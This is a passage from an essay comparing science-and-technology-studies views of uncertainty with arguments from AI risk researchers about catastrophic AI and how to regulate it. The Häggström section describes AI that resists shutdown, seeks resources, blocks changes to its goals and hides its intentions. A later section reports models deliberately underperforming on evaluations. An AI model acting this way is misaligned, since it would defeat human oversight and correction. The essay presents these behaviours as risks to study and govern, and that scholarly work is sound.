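David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) also describes a problem of timing. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was an early twentieth-century royal commission that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with the motor car. He advised choosing technologies that people can monitor and reverse, so that mistakes are easy to correct.

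This *Collingridge dilemma* leaves open whether governments should regulate early. *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?* (2018) accepts that AI will create unforeseeable risks but concludes that it is too early for a general system of regulation, so governments should rely mainly on existing liability law. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar worry, that innovation outpaces regulators, and calls for rules specific to AI. The choice between these positions depends on how hard it would be to undo a mistake. For example, a court can compensate someone who was wrongly refused a loan more easily than it can reverse a change in how a whole profession works.

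Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, asked what governments should do when they cannot predict the effects. She called methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis "technologies of hubris", because they give people too much confidence that experts have considered everything. She wanted to supplement them with "technologies of humility", which are methods and habits of thought for dealing with what nobody can predict or control. They centre on four questions:

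- *What is the purpose?* Jasanoff calls this framing. A policy of testing chemicals one at a time, for example, will never reveal what they do in combination.
- *Who will be hurt?* Analysts often group people by biological traits such as age, and overlook the history, place and social ties that affect how well they cope.
- *Who benefits?* In the late 1990s, activists forced the company Monsanto to back away from a technique for making seeds sterile, which would have prevented poor farmers from replanting their own crops. No official process had dealt adequately with who would gain and who would lose.
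- *How can we know?* People can learn the wrong lesson from a failure. After gas from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the industry improved its accounting and communication. It did not develop ways to assess the danger of moving a plant design from one industrial culture to another.

Jasanoff thought that wider public participation would improve the answers to all four questions, but she acknowledged that it can come too late to affect a decision, and that greater openness can make a dispute worse because each side uses the new information to attack the other. She described her proposals as having "untested force".

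### Four questions about AI

Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, found that lawmakers in the United States and the European Union were converging on the tools of risk regulation. This does not necessarily confine them to the first box of Stirling's matrix, because lawyers use "risk" more loosely than he does. For example, the EU's AI Act treats many uses of AI as high-risk because they appear on a list, not because anyone has calculated a probability. But the word can suggest that all questions about AI have the same kind of answer, whereas the matrix shows how much they differ.

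| | People agree on the possible outcomes | People dispute the outcomes or cannot list them |
|---|---|---|
| **Good basis for probabilities** | **Risk:** How often will this face recognition software suggest the wrong person? | **Ambiguity:** Does this software for predicting reoffending treat two groups of defendants fairly? |
| **No good basis for probabilities** | **Uncertainty:** How many office jobs will AI replace in the next ten years? | **Ignorance:** What will happen when millions of AI agents negotiate and trade with one another? |

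Testers can answer the question about face recognition by running the software on photographs of known people, as the National Physical Laboratory did for the British police. The resulting figure applies only to similar photographs and settings. Everyone knows what it means to lose a job, but no earlier technology is similar enough to AI to use for estimating the odds. Several forecasts with stated assumptions would be more useful than a single number.

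The fairness question is different, because people can agree on every figure and still disagree about the answer. ProPublica found that a piece of software wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. The company that sold it replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. An invented example shows how both statements can be true.

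Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. In each group the software flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 people in the second, 8 of them wrongly. A flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group. But among people who would not have reoffended, the software wrongly flags 40% in the first group (20 of 50) and 10% in the second (8 of 80). More testing cannot show which of these comparisons is the right measure of fairness.

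Some possible effects of AI agents dealing with one another are easy to list, such as secret price-fixing or a sudden market crash. The most important effect may not be among them, so the question of what will happen belongs under ignorance.

People disagree about where human extinction belongs in the matrix. The FTX Future Fund treated loss of control as a risk by giving it a probability of 15%. Someone who thinks the outcome is clearly defined but sees no basis for the figure would call it an uncertainty. Critics who doubt that "superintelligence" describes anything possible dispute the outcome as well. Stirling warns that giving a number in such a case hides the judgments behind it. A forecaster could reply that a government that does nothing is also making a judgment, that the danger is too small to matter. The two views are compatible if forecasters publish a range of estimates with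 the assumptions behind each, and governments do not treat any one of them as a measurement.

### What developers cannot know

In *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (*Journal of Risk Research*, 2021), White and Lidskog, environmental sociologists at Örebro University in Sweden, argue that ignorance is a normal part of every decision about AI, not a failing to be embarrassed about. By "ignorance" they mean whatever lies beyond the limits of knowledge. They dispute the assumption, which people outside an AI company might make, that its engineers know what they have built.

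White and Lidskog give three reasons why developers cannot fully know their own systems. First, developers of a large program have to trust code, hardware and data that they did not produce. Second, the system learns patterns that nobody wrote down. They repeat a story from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose student trained a program to tell photographs with animals from photographs without. The program seemed to work, but it was detecting blurred backgrounds, because photographers tend to blur whatever is behind an animal. Third, a widely used system will encounter rare situations that its training did not cover, and may fail badly in ways no test revealed.

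Research will resolve some of this ignorance, but White and Lidskog identify three limits. Developers cannot learn everything about a system before they release it, because testing takes time and money and trained networks are hard to interpret. New knowledge also exposes new gaps. And some effects are "unknown unknowns", which people recognise only after being surprised by them.

White and Lidskog conclude that places that use AI need safeguards that limit the damage even when nobody foresaw the cause. A hospital could follow this advice by making sure its staff can still treat patients when the software fails. They also call for more research into how AI fails in real settings, and for social scientists to work with developers while remaining independent of them. They think some systems don't deserve fixing, and that police forces, for example, should not try to make crime-predicting software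 fairer if it conflicts with what social scientists know about effective policing.

Developers cannot know everything about AI, but they cannot know everything about aircraft or medicines either. This ignorance matters only if it is large compared with what people need to know to use the system safely. White and Lidskog do not say how much ignorance should stop a release, so a regulator could agree with the article and still not know whether to approve a product. Part of their evidence is also out of date. They wrote that people could understand a neural network only by watching how it responded to new inputs, but researchers have since developed methods that identify some of what happens inside one. Those methods are incomplete, though, and today's general-purpose systems are used in a far wider range of situations than a program that sorts photographs.

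### Why ignorance about AI arouses suspicion

White and Lidskog mention Bostrom's work on superintelligence but say they are interested in more familiar kinds of AI. That choice is reasonable but awkward in an argument about unknown unknowns, and it points to a tension in STS as a whole. If experts' ignorance justified caution about chemicals and nuclear power, it is unclear why people should be suspicious when AI risk researchers appeal to it.

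The first of the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, drawn from histories of environmental hazards, is that governments should acknowledge and respond to ignorance as well as uncertainty and risk. Jasanoff complained that well-defined, short-term risks receive more attention than indeterminate, long-term ones. Critics of AI risk research now make nearly the opposite complaint.

Wynne describes a public meeting in London in 2001 at which a member of a government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee that advised on releasing GM organisms whether it was reasonable for people to worry about unknown unknowns. The chair asked which unknowns. When told that nobody could specify them in advance, he said that scientists could not proceed on the basis of "imaginings from some fevered brow". Wynne cites this as an example of a scientist who does not understand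 ignorance. Anyone who dismisses AI catastrophe merely because it is hypothetical takes the same position as the chair.

STS scholars can answer that admitting ignorance is different from filling it with a scenario. People who admit they do not know what a GM crop will do have a reason to consult farmers and ecologists, compare the crop with other ways of growing food, and ask whether anyone needs it. *Framing 'fracking'* describes Stirling's version of precaution as a reason to open a technology to questions from a wider range of people. In *Uncertainty*, Stirling contrasts this opening up with the political pressure to close a discussion down. People who say the unknown danger is a superintelligence escaping human control have already narrowed the discussion. Their scenario makes computer scientists the relevant experts and control of the machine the obvious remedy, and leaves little reason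 to consult a nurse or a benefits claimant.

This answer also explains why critics distrust AI companies that emphasise how little anyone knows. Unlike promoters of GM crops, who tended to deny ignorance, some AI companies openly admit it. That admission means little if the company then releases the product on schedule and lets nobody else influence the decision. If the company profits from leaving questions unanswered, its position comes close to strategic ignorance.

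The distinction is useful, but scenarios can also prompt decisions. A warning that CFCs might do something unexpected would have applied equally to every other chemical, so it would have been no reason to restrict CFCs in particular. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland gave governments a reason by proposing a specific mechanism for ozone damage. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Wynne relates that NASA had missed the hole in its own satellite data because its software treated readings that low as errors. A specific scenario can help people decide where to look, and the harm comes when they refuse to consider any other. AI risk researchers do not all rely on one scenario, and some of their arguments for precaution start from how little anyone knows.

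Wider participation also helps less with a technology that does not yet exist. Cumbrian farmers had spent their lives with sheep, and nurses and benefits claimants have seen how current software fails. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI system far more capable than people. The public still has every right to say what risks it will accept and what it wants from AI, but it cannot supply the missing facts about such a system.

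Consulting more people also takes time. Wynne argues that surprises become more likely when companies rush to make money from immature science, and suggests that the public should discuss why speed seems so essential. This argument for slowing down does not depend on any particular catastrophe. On this reasoning, STS scholars could have supported a six-month pause in 2023 while rejecting every scenario in the letter that proposed it. They could still have objected to its plan for the pause, which left AI laboratories and independent experts to write the safety rules.

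## How AI risk researchers reply

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) examined whether such requests go both ways. Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes mainly with AI safety, expected to find each camp accusing the other of diverting attention from its concerns, but nearly all the calls for the other side to stop raising its concerns came from AI ethics. In the other direction he found little more than a snide remark by Yudkowsky and a comment by Hinton, who said that machines replacing us as the most intelligent beings is a more serious threat than bias, but that bias also needs urgent attention.

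This is one reader's impression of the literature and is not based on a count. Also, people whose subject already gets news coverage have little reason to ask others to stop discussing theirs, and they can draw attention away from another subject without making such a request.

Häggström questions whether attention to AI safety crowds out attention to AI ethics. He treats them as two parts of a larger subject, the consequences of AI for society. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on that subject. If that number is fixed, ten more articles on extinction mean ten fewer on bias. But if frightening stories raise the total to 130, and 20 of the extra 30 are about extinction, there are ten more on bias. Häggström calls crowding out an empirical question and thinks critics have been too sure of the answer.

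He thinks it may be even more important to ask whether the risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, money and attention should go elsewhere, but if she is wrong, asking people to stop discussing the risk is a serious mistake. A real risk can still get too much attention, as Roache's reply to Nordmann implied, but nobody can judge how much it deserves without some view of how real it is.

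### An argument from capabilities and goals

Häggström's case has three premises:

- *Possibility.* People can build a machine that is vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking it would need to take over the world.
- *Timing.* They can do so in the not-too-distant future.
- *Goals.* Unless its makers ensure that the machine's goals fit human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

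If all three premises are true, people who keep building more capable AI without solving the problem of its goals risk creating something that works against them. The premises have to be plausible rather than certain, because the conclusion is only that there is a risk.

In support of the first premise, Häggström points out that evolution produced human intelligence through crude trial and error. It would be strange if trial and error had happened to produce the best possible mind. The argument assumes that intelligence is information processing, which he accepts but some critics do not.

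Häggström is less sure about timing. A well-known forecast from 2020 put the decisive breakthrough about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. He pays most attention to whether AI can do AI research, because a system with that ability would speed up the development of its successors.

The premise about goals rests partly on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom's example is a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, since a machine could understand human morality without sharing it.

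According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, machines with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Whether a machine's goal is to make paperclips or cure diseases, it cannot achieve that goal if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has reasons to acquire resources, to stop people changing its goals, and to hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. Häggström adds that it would not need robots, because it could persuade or deceive people into doing physical work.

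If the prediction about hidden intentions is right, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that a system is safe. But if someone treats bad behaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence of hidden danger, no test could count against their theory, and Burrell's complaint about predictions that cannot be disproven would be fair. Researchers can avoid this problem only by finding ways to detect deception without the system's cooperation.

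Häggström complains that critics in AI ethics rarely say which premise of the argument for AI risk is false. Some do, such as Hanna and Bender, who denied that language models could reason, although their description no longer fits current models. The complaint is fairer against critics who argue only about who benefits from the warnings, because their argument would be the same whether or not the danger existed.

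Häggström also speculates about the critics' psychology. Speakers who habitually open talks with a *Terminator* joke may come to believe the whole subject is silly. People who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone. Häggström admits this is the most speculative part of his essay. Like attempts to discredit AI safety by tracing it to science fiction, it addresses where a view comes from rather than whether it is true.

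### The larger the damage, the lower the bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) accuses *Nature*'s editors of overlooking a basic rule of safety: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas of institutions that face uncertainty and decide which mistake they would rather make. An emergency department treats many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because sending home a single real case could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

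Price uses accident rates in spaceflight and aviation to consider how much risk from AI would be acceptable. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 launches, while its managers said they aimed for 1 in 100,000. Commercial airlines have about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident for every 10 million flights. Price suggests the airline figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could kill everyone.

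Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths, as risk assessors do, shows how generous that limit is.

| | Deaths if it happens | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shuttle launch, managers' target** | 7 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00007 |
| **Shuttle launch, engineers' estimate** | 7 | 1 in 100 | 0.07 |
| **AI catastrophe at the airlines' accident rate** | 8 billion | 1 in 10 million | 800 |

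Even if the probability of an AI catastrophe were as low as the airlines' rate, the expected number of deaths would be more than 11,000 times that of a shuttle launch at the engineers' estimate of the risk. For AI's expected deaths to equal the launch's 0.07, the probability of catastrophe would have to be about 1 in 114 billion. Dismissing the danger therefore requires extraordinary confidence, and Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to justify it.

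The rule is much more useful for deciding which dangers to investigate than for choosing what to do about them. Before a government bans or restricts something, it needs some reason to think that the measure would reduce the danger and do more good than harm, and a very large number of possible deaths is not evidence of either.

Price considers an objection known as Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger offers his victim an enormous reward for handing over a wallet. The victim does not believe him, but if the promised reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to make handing it over worthwhile. By similar reasoning, anyone could block any technology by imagining a large enough disaster. Price calls this a reasonable point, but replies that decision makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the claimed probabilities for AI are far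 from tiny. The second reply depends on those probabilities, which many critics think are simply made up.

### Are the probabilities invented?

Müller and Spielkamp write for AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that investigates automated decisions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, they argue that expected-value calculations about AI catastrophe create false precision. The chance of a coin landing heads can be estimated from many tosses, but estimates for an AI catastrophe come from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened. Multiplying even a 1% chance by the value of countless future generations makes every present concern look trivial.

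Müller and Spielkamp say they also take long-term risks seriously, but they suspect that the arithmetic favours disasters with short, simple causes. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity then cannot deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as a misaligned AI, but it gets far less attention from people who make such calculations.

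Müller and Spielkamp's objection to counting future generations does not apply to Price's numbers, which include only people alive today. Häggström still accepts the argument from future generations but has become reluctant to use it in public because it can make the danger sound remote. Müller and Spielkamp also object that rights are not quantities for others to trade away. A risk researcher could agree and reply that exposing people to a risk of death without their consent also violates their rights.

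*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), contains the most detailed case against these probability estimates. They look for grounds on which a forecaster could convince a sceptic. An insurer can use records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls as size increases. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong records as forecasters. Estimates towards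 the high end of the AI experts' range were at least 100 times those towards the low end of the forecasters' range.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

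Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts to justify burdensome rules, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, because they think the people burdened deserve an explanation they could accept. They do not object to forecasting as research.

Price replies that decision makers have to use rough probabilities whenever they cannot avoid a choice, and that doing nothing is itself a choice. Bengio suggests averaging over a range of probabilities, for example from a poll of experts. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The average is about one in 1,000, which across 8 billion people means 8 million expected deaths. Nearly all of those expected deaths come from the 1% estimate, which the official thinks is probably wrong.

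This explains why uncertainty does not reassure risk researchers. It also shows how much influence the method gives to whoever offers the highest estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect high estimates because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. As Price argues, declining to give a number still leaves a policy in place, but the estimates are guesses all the same. They are much easier to defend as a reason to find out more than as the sole justification for a rule that places a heavy burden on people.

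### Acting before the evidence arrives

Some risk researchers treat uncertainty as a reason to act early. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio observes that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, while nobody knows when AI will match human abilities. Before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers thought such capabilities were decades away. A government that waits until the date is clear may have no time to prepare. Bengio therefore wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about.

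Bengio accepts that a precautionary slowdown in AI development could mean finding a cure for cancer a bit later, but he thinks a safer path is worth the delay. Some people would die in the meantime, so his argument depends on the danger from AI being large enough to outweigh those deaths.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain why evidence arrives slowly enough to create their "evidence dilemma". Companies withhold much of what they know about their training data and internal tests. Training a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists cannot repeat the work. Companies may run the most capable systems internally before outsiders can examine them. In experiments, some models have performed worse in evaluations than they could, which might hide dangerous abilities.

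Standard tests can also miss more ordinary harms. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. The models still scored about as well as before on standard tests, so a company relying on those tests would not have noticed the increase in errors.

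The dilemma does not by itself favour early action, and Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy. Narayanan was one of their senior advisers and Kapoor one of their writers, which suggests that people can accept the dilemma while disagreeing about forecasts of extinction. In July 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave more weight to early action, warning in its *Preliminary Report* that by the time governments have clear evidence, they may be unable to act on it. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, as saying that science "cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Scientists cannot offer such a guarantee for many other technologies either, so its absence is a reason for concern only if there is also evidence that the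 danger is plausible.

STS scholars have little reason to reject this reasoning, since it is close to the Collingridge dilemma. The main difference is that Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the ignorance to specific causes that governments could change, including companies' secrecy.

### Demands for more proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments that insist on strong evidence before regulating AI can make that evidence harder to get. They present three statements urging delay or caution until the evidence improves, and invite readers to guess who made them. A doctor made one to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, the physicist Fred Singer made another about climate change in 1990, and members of Congress made the third in a 2024 letter opposing a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

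The comparison draws on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how industries and their allies delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. These groups rarely had to prove that a product was safe; they only had to keep saying that scientists disagreed. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

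Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence about AI is lopsided, which is very close to work in and around STS. The historian Robert Proctor, who studied the tobacco industry, helped to establish agnotology, the study of how people produce ignorance. Casper and colleagues cite Kuhn on the human choices behind science, and they give further reasons for the imbalance. Developers can easily train a language model to stop making openly prejudiced statements, but subtler biases in its associations are harder to measure and often remain. A review of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they overwhelmingly valued technical performance over people's rights. Casper and colleagues also quote legal guidance that warns companies about engineers who describe dangers in emails, because a court might read the emails, and this warning fits McGoey's concept of strategic ignorance.

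The tobacco comparison has a weakness. In 1964, a year before the doctor testified, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. People who asked for more proof after that were resisting existing evidence. Nobody has a comparable count of deaths from AI systems escaping human control, so people who ask for more evidence of that danger may be asking sincerely. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as a single group.

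The comparison fits present harms better. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, who called regulation of AI discrimination a solution to a problem that "really doesn't exist" because there had been no massive evidence of it. Critics who dismiss catastrophic risk as unproven should be wary, because opponents can use the same standard of proof against them.

Casper and colleagues avoid much of the argument over probabilities by distinguishing two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process regulation* governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutritional information. Poor understanding may justify postponing a ban, but it is a good reason to require information straight away. They list 15 process measures, including a register of advanced systems, independent risk assessments, reports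 of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, Britain had adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

These measures partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a government can justify a register without claiming to know the chance of extinction. They also impose relatively little burden if the danger turns out to be small. Casper and colleagues concede that the amount of money or computing power behind a system is a poor guide to its risk, but they think using it to decide who must register would, at worst, give a few companies unnecessary paperwork.

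### Who gains from the warnings?

*Nature*'s editors suggest that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because profits are safe if it never happens and no longer matter if it does.

Many of the people who give these warnings do not run or work for AI companies. Price mentions Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio is an academic who founded LawZero, a non-profit working on safer AI. Like most researchers, he has a project to fund and a reputation to protect, but he gains nothing from chatbot sales.

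In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026, Bengio said he understood why people suspected "a marketing stunt", but that many independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour of recent AI agents. He also attacked the companies' claim that a race prevents them from slowing down, replying that the race is a product of their own choices. He called for governments to license the most advanced AI, require liability insurance, and make developers demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe before training or releasing it.

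Such rules would cost AI companies money and could reduce next year's profits, even if the risk of extinction does not. This is a problem for Müller and Spielkamp's argument. But licensing can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, so a company that asks for regulation is not necessarily acting against its own interests.

A self-interested warning can still be true. Price advises institutions to expect attacks on the motives of people who report dangers, and to ignore the attacks unless they affect the credibility of the advice. That exception matters when a company describes tests that outsiders can't repeat, because listeners have to decide how far to trust the company. The speaker's motive matters much less when outsiders can check the evidence.

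Risk researchers do not always follow this advice themselves. Bengio points out that many people who want faster AI development have a financial interest in it. Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had commercial ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not refute the article, just as Altman's interest in OpenAI does not refute the statement on extinction he signed. Häggström concedes part of the critics' case against Altman and the heads of the other leading laboratories, who at least pay lip service to safety while racing ahead.

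### Who decides what counts as a risk?

Price's rule tells people to take large dangers seriously, and he advises them to listen to experts, as far as they can tell who the experts are. STS scholars have spent decades studying how people decide who counts as an expert. British officials dealing with contaminated sheep, for example, did not count the farmers. Price says that the engineers in the *Challenger* disaster understood the danger and managers overruled them. But Vaughan found that the engineers had also come to accept the damaged seals, so managers who listened carefully to them in earlier years would have been told that the shuttle was safe enough to fly.

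Experts also cannot decide on their own how safe is safe enough. Price takes his limit from commercial aviation, but airline passengers choose to fly and get a journey in return. Bengio told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all", a principle consistent with Jasanoff's and Wynne's work. Yet his proposals require developers to satisfy independent experts, and he says little about how anyone else would help set the standard.

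The choice of which risks to cover raises the same problem. Bengio and colleagues left out bias and privacy, but the UN panel, which has members from every region, also covers human rights, the environment and child safety. Its wider scope answers the complaint that official science ignores present harms, though scientists and other experts still decide what the evidence means.

Casper and colleagues describe their 15 measures as neutral between different risks, but most apply only to "frontier" systems or the companies that develop them. The software that led Detroit police to Robert Williams was far from a frontier system, so most of these measures would not have required its supplier to report anything.

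## Positions that treat present harms and catastrophic risks together

Hinton said in a 2023 television interview that his worries about AI were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate the two kinds of worry, because harms like those Gebru studies could build up until they cause a catastrophe.

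### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could destroy humanity or ruin its future. The *decisive* hypothesis is that this would happen through an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent machine pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust, until some trigger caused a collapse from which society could not recover. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which no single emission does much damage.

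The damage also spreads differently. The machine in Bostrom's paperclip story acquires computing power, uses it to acquire more, and soon reaches every important system. In the accumulative case, separate AI systems each damage one part of society, and these harms worsen one another. For example, people who no longer believe official information will cope badly with a long power cut.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined crisis in 2040. The table follows one path through it and compares each step with what has already happened.

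| Step in the scenario | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governments spy on their critics | Documented | Kasirzadeh cites spyware used against opposition politicians in Greece and civil society in Poland. Spyware does not need AI, though AI makes it cheaper to analyse what it collects. |
| People who think they are being watched censor themselves | Documented in some places | Researchers found this in a qualitative study in Uganda and Zimbabwe, which cannot show how common it is. |
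| AI-generated fakes make rational public debate nearly impossible | Partly documented | Convincing fakes exist, but nobody has shown that they have had this effect. |
| An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents | Partly documented | In December 2015 hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, without AI. Nobody has managed anything on the scale of the scenario. |
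| Blackouts crash markets that automated trading has already made unstable | Partly documented | Automated trading worsened the "flash crash" of May 2010, but US share prices recovered much of their loss within the hour. |
| Riots spread, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars | Imagined | |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | Imagined | |

The earliest steps are the best documented, but none of the evidence connects them to a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh recommends computer simulations to investigate how the harms might combine. A long chain of steps is also less likely than any single step in it. If each of the last five steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the final collapse would have a probability of about 3%. But the accumulative hypothesis does not depend on this chain. A weakened society could fail in many ways, which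 raises the total probability by an unknown amount.

One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is also an example of recovery, since scientists shared the virus's genome across borders within weeks and companies had vaccines within a year. Connections between countries spread help as well as damage, so the argument needs a reason to think damage would spread faster.

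Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor them. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of regulators, each responsible for one sector, that would share information and look for signs that the harms were approaching a dangerous threshold. The network would supplement central, international control of the most advanced AI, which Kasirzadeh considers appropriate for decisive risks. But the paper leaves open how to set the thresholds, and without them the regulators could not tell which signs warranted concern.

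### Four questions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that dividing the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, and that the connections between their concerns deserved more attention. A year later, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone identified four separate questions that people combine when they use these labels:

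- How advanced is the AI?
- How far in the future are its effects?
- How certain are they?
- How extreme are they?

A risk can be long-term in some respects but not others. A data centre that burns gas today uses existing technology, and scientists understand the effect of its emissions well, but some of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries. Kasirzadeh's scenario involves distant, uncertain and extreme effects but does not require a superintelligence. Someone who dismisses "long-term risk" because superintelligence seems impossible has therefore given no reason to dismiss this scenario.

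### Criticism from inside existential risk research

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) write as researchers who want to reform the study of existential risk. They think the field relies too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach" that combines a strong form of longtermism with the beliefs that people should explore ways of becoming more than human and that a future with more happy lives is better.

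These values affect what the field counts as a disaster. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. The survey is weak evidence about existential risk researchers because they were not the people surveyed. But the main point, that a small group's idea of a good future should not settle which risks everyone else must take, does not depend on the survey. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study what could cause extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having.

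Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's *threat-based models*. Researchers list hazards such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI, then ask which of them could kill everyone. Disaster specialists also ask who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and whether the response could make matters worse. A moderate volcanic eruption, for example, could do enormous damage if it disabled infrastructure on which many countries depend. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field looking for a single hazard that kills everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They think researchers favour AI over climate change partly because there are fewer facts to contradict a dramatic story about future AI.

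Cremer and Kemp's third complaint is technological determinism. Key texts treat dangerous technologies as more or less inevitable and recommend developing the protective ones first. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord names AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but he recommends research into safe AGI rather than delay or democratic control. Cremer and Kemp reply that people have stopped technologies before. The United States seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty against such methods seems to have curtailed further research. But governments could give up weather warfare more easily than a profitable technology, because its military value was doubtful and no large industry depended on it.

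Parts of this critique fit the field's older texts better than its recent ones. Price's calculation counts only people alive today, Bengio wants governments to license the most advanced AI, and MIRI wants them to be able to halt it. Cremer and Kemp also warn that governments can use the fear of extinction to justify emergency powers, and these newer proposals make that warning more relevant. The threat of nuclear war, for example, led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. An "off switch" for AI would need rules about who may use it and who can overrule that person.

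### What belongs to AI safety?

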